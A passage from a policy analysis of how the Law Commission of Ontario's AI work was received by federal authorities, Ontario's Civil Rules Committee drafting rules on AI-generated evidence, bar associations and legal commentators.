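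TBS can still regulate what federal departments do with their own systems. The AIA has a category for decisions about public safety and law enforcement, and the proposed list of unacceptable uses included some forms of predictive policing. Provincial police and criminal courts, which were the LCO's main concern, are outside TBS's authority.

### Indirect routes

The LCO's ideas could have reached TBS through people and organizations that worked with the LCO. Scassa, whom Bitar and colleagues cite, sat on the LCO's advisory committee. A general counsel from the federal Department of Justice advised on *Accountable AI*. The Canadian Human Rights Commission, the LCO's partner in a joint AI project, attended a roundtable in fall 2022. The commission is the most plausible channel for the human rights changes because human rights are its field. But for the same reason, it would probably have concluded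 without the LCO that a federal directive should mention them.

Scassa's case has a similar problem because she was an established critic of the Directive in her own right. If TBS cited her, that cannot count as a citation of the LCO, since both organisations may have been reading the same scholar.

The LCO's work may also have influenced the Directive through background research. TBS began the fourth review with literature reviews and scans of law and practice in other jurisdictions, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. A competent search of Canadian material would probably have found the LCO's reports. If the working papers list them, the grade would rise to citation.

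### The national AI strategy and the lapsed bill

The LCO also contributed to the federal government's consultation on a national AI strategy. This counts as participation, and would count as citation only if the strategy or its supporting papers referred to the LCO.

The LCO had less opportunity to influence the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022 and which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have regulated mainly private companies, a subject the LCO's 2021 paper had left out. In 2022, TBS promised to adopt a definition of bias in the Directive consistent with the Act if it became law, and respondents in the second round wanted the Directive's privacy measures to fit with C-27. Neither summary links the bill to the LCO. A brief from the LCO or a mention of its work in committee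 would count as participation or citation, but neither could have led to adoption because the bill never passed.

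## How have courts, lawyers and scholars used and criticised the work?

Judges and lawyers have engaged most closely with the LCO's AI work over draft court rules. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee consulted the LCO in 2025 on how courts should treat AI-generated evidence, and the committee's later draft addresses bias, as the LCO had urged. No known judgment cites the LCO's AI publications, and the bar associations' main submissions on AI do not mention the LCO.

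### Judgments

Web searches found no Canadian judgment that cites the LCO's AI publications. Such searches can easily miss a footnote in a long decision, so a full-text search of CanLII, the public database of Canadian decisions, might reveal a citation.

Judges have had many opportunities to cite the work. Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial* counted 388 AI-related decisions in 77 courts and tribunals between 2021 and mid-2025, and the annual number rose from 47 in 2021 to 107 in 2024. It counted any decision containing a term such as "facial recognition" or "autonomous vehicle", so an unknown share of the cases had nothing to do with government decisions.

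The LCO also wrote mainly for legislators and officials. A judge reviewing a refused benefit must apply the existing law on fairness and the Charter, and cannot create a public register or an AI Commissioner. *Accountable AI* mostly posed questions about notice and reasons, which judges rule on regularly. The lack of known citations is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the work.

### The proposed rules on AI evidence

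In July 2025, the Civil Rules Committee's subcommittee on AI, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, asked the legal profession to comment on four proposed changes to the Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in Ontario's civil courts. According to Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*, the first would define AI, and the second would require a party using AI-generated evidence to identify the software and show that its output was valid and reliable. The third would let parties challenge the authenticity of AI evidence, and the fourth would set criteria for AI evidence of the kind an expert would normally give.

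In its *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) supported all four proposals and asked for changes to their details. Several members of the subcommittee had already attended the LCO's roundtable on AI evidence in criminal cases that August.

One request was to cover evidence that AI had modified as well as evidence it had generated. Drawing on an article by law professor Mary D. Fan, the LCO pointed out that sharpening a blurry video is much more common than fabricating one. A party would have to say what it had altered and how, and hand over the original and altered versions early enough for the other side to find an expert.

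The LCO worried mainly that people who can't afford an expert may be unable to challenge an opponent's AI evidence or defend their own. It proposed a general rule that courts consider access to justice when applying the new provisions.

The LCO also objected to the test for suspected fakes. Under the July proposal, if evidence could reasonably be both fabricated and believed, the party offering it would have to show that its probative value (how far it helps to prove something) exceeded its prejudicial effect (how far it might distort the court's reasoning). The LCO thought this was the wrong test for a video that might be fake, and proposed asking whether the evidence was reliable enough to consider.

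There is still a case for considering prejudice. At a webinar reported in Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026), Lauwers cited research suggesting that a deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake, continues to influence people after they learn it is false. He raised the argument that someone other than the trial judge should decide whether material is fake. If the trial judge had to watch a video to test its reliability, the test would not prevent this influence.

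### The disagreement over bias

The July proposals did not mention bias. The LCO asked that expert AI evidence rest on "representative" data and come from a system audited for fairness. According to the LCO's paraphrase, Lauwers accepted at a town hall in October 2025 that bias was a concern but thought it too complex to put into a rule yet, because all AI contains some bias and nobody agrees on how to measure it.

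In *AI and Bias*, Lindsay (2025) answered on the LCO's behalf on 1 December, the day before the subcommittee's consultation on the subject. She pointed out that the subcommittee was willing to require proof that an AI system is valid and reliable, although there is no agreed test for those qualities either. Unlike an AI system, a human expert must swear to be impartial and can be cross-examined about bias. She also noted that the federal government already requires departments to assess their systems for bias and that New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools.

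She also narrowed the request. A party would need an audit only if the court or another party called for one, and would have to disclose any bias but would not have to correct it.

Lindsay's point about consistency is persuasive, but her draft could conflict with the LCO's concern about cost. It would let any party call for an audit, so a wealthy company could demand one from a self-represented opponent who had relied on an ordinary AI tool. A judge would need the power to refuse such a demand.

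### What the 2026 draft contains

On 3 November, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the subcommittee had produced what Lauwers called a "seriously amended set of rules". The committee had submitted them to Attorney General Doug Downey, and Lauwers expected revised wording that month. The table compares the LCO's requests with the draft as Wilbur described it.

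| Issue | Proposal, July 2025 | LCO's request | Draft, as reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Technologies that "replicate human intelligence" | The OECD's broader definition, reviewed every two years | Not reported |
| Disclosed AI evidence | Evidence generated wholly or partly by AI | Evidence generated or modified by AI | Evidence produced wholly or partly by AI |
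| Information about the system | Software, categories of training data, proof of validity and reliability | The same as a minimum, with more if the court orders it | Court may require the system's identity, training data, inputs, prompts, and proof of validity and reliability |
| Suspected fakes | Probative value must exceed prejudicial effect | Party must show sufficient reliability | Presumption against admitting undisclosed AI content |
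| Bias | Not mentioned | Representative data and a bias audit | Sampling bias and unlawful discrimination are "priority concerns" |
| Access to justice | Not mentioned | Courts must consider it | Not reported |

The draft came closer to the LCO's position on bias. Sampling bias arises when data do not represent the people a system assesses, which is the problem the LCO addressed with the word "representative". However, Wilbur did not mention an audit. He also did not report what would overcome the presumption against undisclosed AI content, so it is unclear whether the LCO's reliability test replaced the one the LCO had criticised.

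The draft may have moved away from the LCO on disclosure. The July text said that a party "shall" identify the software and data, while Wilbur reported that a court "may" require it. The attention to prompts (the instructions a user gives an AI system) did not come from the LCO's list of amendments. Lauwers was concerned that a prompt's wording can distort the answer, but also that prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft leaves disclosure to the judge.

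The change on bias is the closest the LCO has come to visibly changing a public body's position on AI. Lauwers had favoured leaving bias out, the LCO objected in writing, and a year later bias was prominent in the draft. But the Ontario Bar Association's *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated two days after the LCO's first submission, also pointed out that the disclosure rule did not deal with bias. The draft's two categories also match a distinction Lauwers himself had drawn at the town hall, between human rights problems and sample bias.

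Wilbur did not credit any respondent with the change. The evidence therefore supports the view that the LCO participated and that the change is in line with its position, but not yet that its recommendation was adopted. An explanatory note crediting the LCO would settle the question. Because the Rules of Civil Procedure are binding law, such a note would also weaken the criticism that nothing the LCO recommended on AI has become law.

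Other lawyers wanted less regulation of evidence than the LCO did. The Toronto Lawyers' Association asked whether new rules were necessary, since existing law already requires parties to show that photographs and electronic records are authentic. The Ontario Bar Association (OBA) generally supported the proposals but worried that ordinary witnesses would need a computer science expert. It suggested that courts approve some programs in advance or accept reusable certificates from experts. The OBA also insisted that courts admit no AI-generated expert report without a human expert to testify. In its submission, the LCO accepted the proposed criteria for AI expert evidence but did not make that demand.

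### The bar associations on AI legislation

The Ontario Bar Association, which has close to 16,000 members, filed a submission on Bill 194 on 12 November 2024, five months after the LCO's first submission. The association did not mention the LCO but agreed with the LCO's central complaint. It wrote that virtually all the bill's substance would come through regulations and directives, without debate in the Legislature, and urged the government to put more detail in the Act.

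The OBA and the LCO disagreed about what that detail should be. The OBA feared that a broad definition of AI would cover ordinary tools such as predictive typing in emails. It asked for rules that account for institutions' different sizes, and for an exemption from disclosure for privileged, sensitive and confidential information. Protecting legal advice is compatible with the public register the LCO wanted, but exempting anything "confidential" could let vendors withhold much of what the register was meant to show. The OBA did not ask for independent oversight, mandatory AI impact assessments or a commitment to human rights, all of which were central to the LCO's submissions.

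The Canadian Bar Association (CBA) was closer to the LCO on regulation. Both responded to a consultation on a national AI strategy run by the federal department ISED, the CBA through its sections on intellectual property and on privacy and access to information, according to CBA National. The CBA's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* does not mention the LCO.

The CBA argued that "voluntary guidance falls short" and called for legislation with duties that rise with risk. It wanted a public register of federal AI systems, early impact assessments with public summaries, fairness testing, and bans or tight controls on unacceptable uses. The LCO made very similar requests in its *National Sprint on Canada's AI Strategy* (2025). Registers and risk tiers were already common in AI policy by then, so without a citation the overlap is convergence rather than influence.

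The CBA wanted one law for the public and private sectors, with higher duties for government because people cannot opt out of public services. The LCO recommended starting with a statute for federal public-sector systems, which would later serve as a model for regulating private-sector systems.

The CBA also gave much more weight to commercial secrecy. It proposed a federal trade secrets statute covering algorithms, training data and model weights (the learned values that determine how a model behaves), and wanted information from companies' regulatory tests to be protected against access-to-information requests. The LCO had long opposed letting vendors use trade secrets to block scrutiny of government systems. The two aims can coexist if vendors give the government enough evidence for public assessments, which the CBA also wanted. But the CBA did not say which interest should prevail when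 someone challenging a decision needs to examine a protected algorithm.

In a later submission, summarised in CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026), the CBA opposed labelling every use of AI in content. It proposed requiring disclosure where people would otherwise take AI-generated or altered material as authentic. This position does not contradict the LCO's call for registers, which would not label individual documents or images.

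### Commentary and scholarship

The Canadian online legal magazine Slaw published an early outside review of *Regulating AI*, titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*. The reviewer welcomed the LCO's combination of binding law and softer guidance, and asked what guidelines could achieve if the people using AI, including governments, were not inclined to be ethical. The reviewer gave facial recognition as an example of a technology that binding law could ban because its potential for abuse was too serious to manage with restrictions.

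The reviewer also highlighted the LCO's objection that sorting systems into only "high" and "low" risk leaves too much space in between. The LCO preferred the Federal Directive's four levels and its baseline duties for every system. The reviewer had one mild reservation, which was that the paper seemed to use "AI" and "automated decision-making" largely interchangeably. The difference can matter in drafting a law, since a simple program that applies fixed rules can decide a benefit claim without being AI under a narrow definition.

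Other coverage is weaker evidence of independent opinion. Canadian Lawyer's *The train is coming* explained the 2021 recommendations through an interview with Nye Thomas and quoted no one else. Lindsay wrote an earlier Slaw article, listed in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Automated Decision-Making and the Civil and Administrative Justice System* (2020), so it is not an outside assessment.

There is too little evidence to judge how far scholars have used or disputed the LCO's reports. Answering that would take a systematic search of law journals for articles that test the LCO's arguments, excluding those that only list its reports in a footnote.

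Such a search would have to account for the scholars who helped the LCO. Besides Teresa Scassa, its advisory committee included the law professors Jennifer Raso, Jonathon Penney and Abdi Aidid, and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, according to the Law Commission of Ontario. If one of them cites an LCO report, that counts as a citation but not as an independent endorsement. The LCO also took ideas from scholars. Its paper included Scassa's point that a directive gives individuals no rights, and Slaw's reviewer repeated the point from that paper, so Scassa, the LCO and Slaw are not three separate authorities for it.

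The LCO has since begun to support research directly. In September 2026, it and Osgoode Hall Law School named Jake Effoduh, a law professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, the first holder of a research fellowship. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Announcing the Inaugural Raj Anand LCO Access to Justice Research Fellow* (2026), Effoduh will draft an accountability framework for algorithms in Ontario's administrative justice system, focusing particularly on the tribunals that hear human rights, housing and social benefits cases. His work may be valuable, but because the LCO supports it, it will not be independent evidence of how scholars received the LCO's reports.

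### The focus on the public sector

Most of the Law Commission of Ontario's AI work concerns governments, as the commission acknowledged in its submission on the national strategy. Neither the bar associations nor the Slaw reviewer criticised this focus, though the CBA's call for a single statute amounts to an alternative.

Private systems can do many of the same harms. The CBA named hiring, workplace monitoring, credit and insurance among the areas where trust is most fragile. Lindsay described a lending algorithm that never considers sex but marks applicants down for part-time work or gaps in employment, which are more common among women. A government register or rules on how public bodies explain their decisions would not help a woman refused a loan in this way. This gap became more serious when the federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, aimed mainly at companies, lapsed.

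Provincial jurisdiction does not explain the focus well. The provinces have broad authority over contracts, consumer protection and most workplaces, although the federal government regulates some industries, including banks. The LCO has completed a project on consumer protection in the digital marketplace.

A better reason is that governments must comply with the Charter and the law of procedural fairness, and can take away a person's liberty or children. This justifies starting with the public sector and holding it to a higher standard, but not leaving private systems to voluntary guidelines. The LCO agrees, and told the federal government that many of the risks are the same in both sectors and that private systems should also be subject to duties on human rights, privacy, impact assessment, bias and auditing. That list, which the LCO did not present as complete, omitted public registers,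 remedies and independent oversight. A person harmed by a private system would need at least a remedy, and the LCO has given much less detail about what that remedy should be.

Private companies can already use some of the LCO's work, such as the voluntary HRIA, which the LCO and the OHRC are revising after consultations. The proposed evidence rules would go further, since they would apply to any party in a civil lawsuit, including an employer or insurer that relies on AI evidence. But they would not regulate how a company used AI before the dispute reached court.

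The Law Commission of Ontario also lists current projects on workplace surveillance and on intimate images and deepfakes. In both areas, private employers or individuals often cause the harm, so the LCO will have to decide which duties and remedies should apply outside government.
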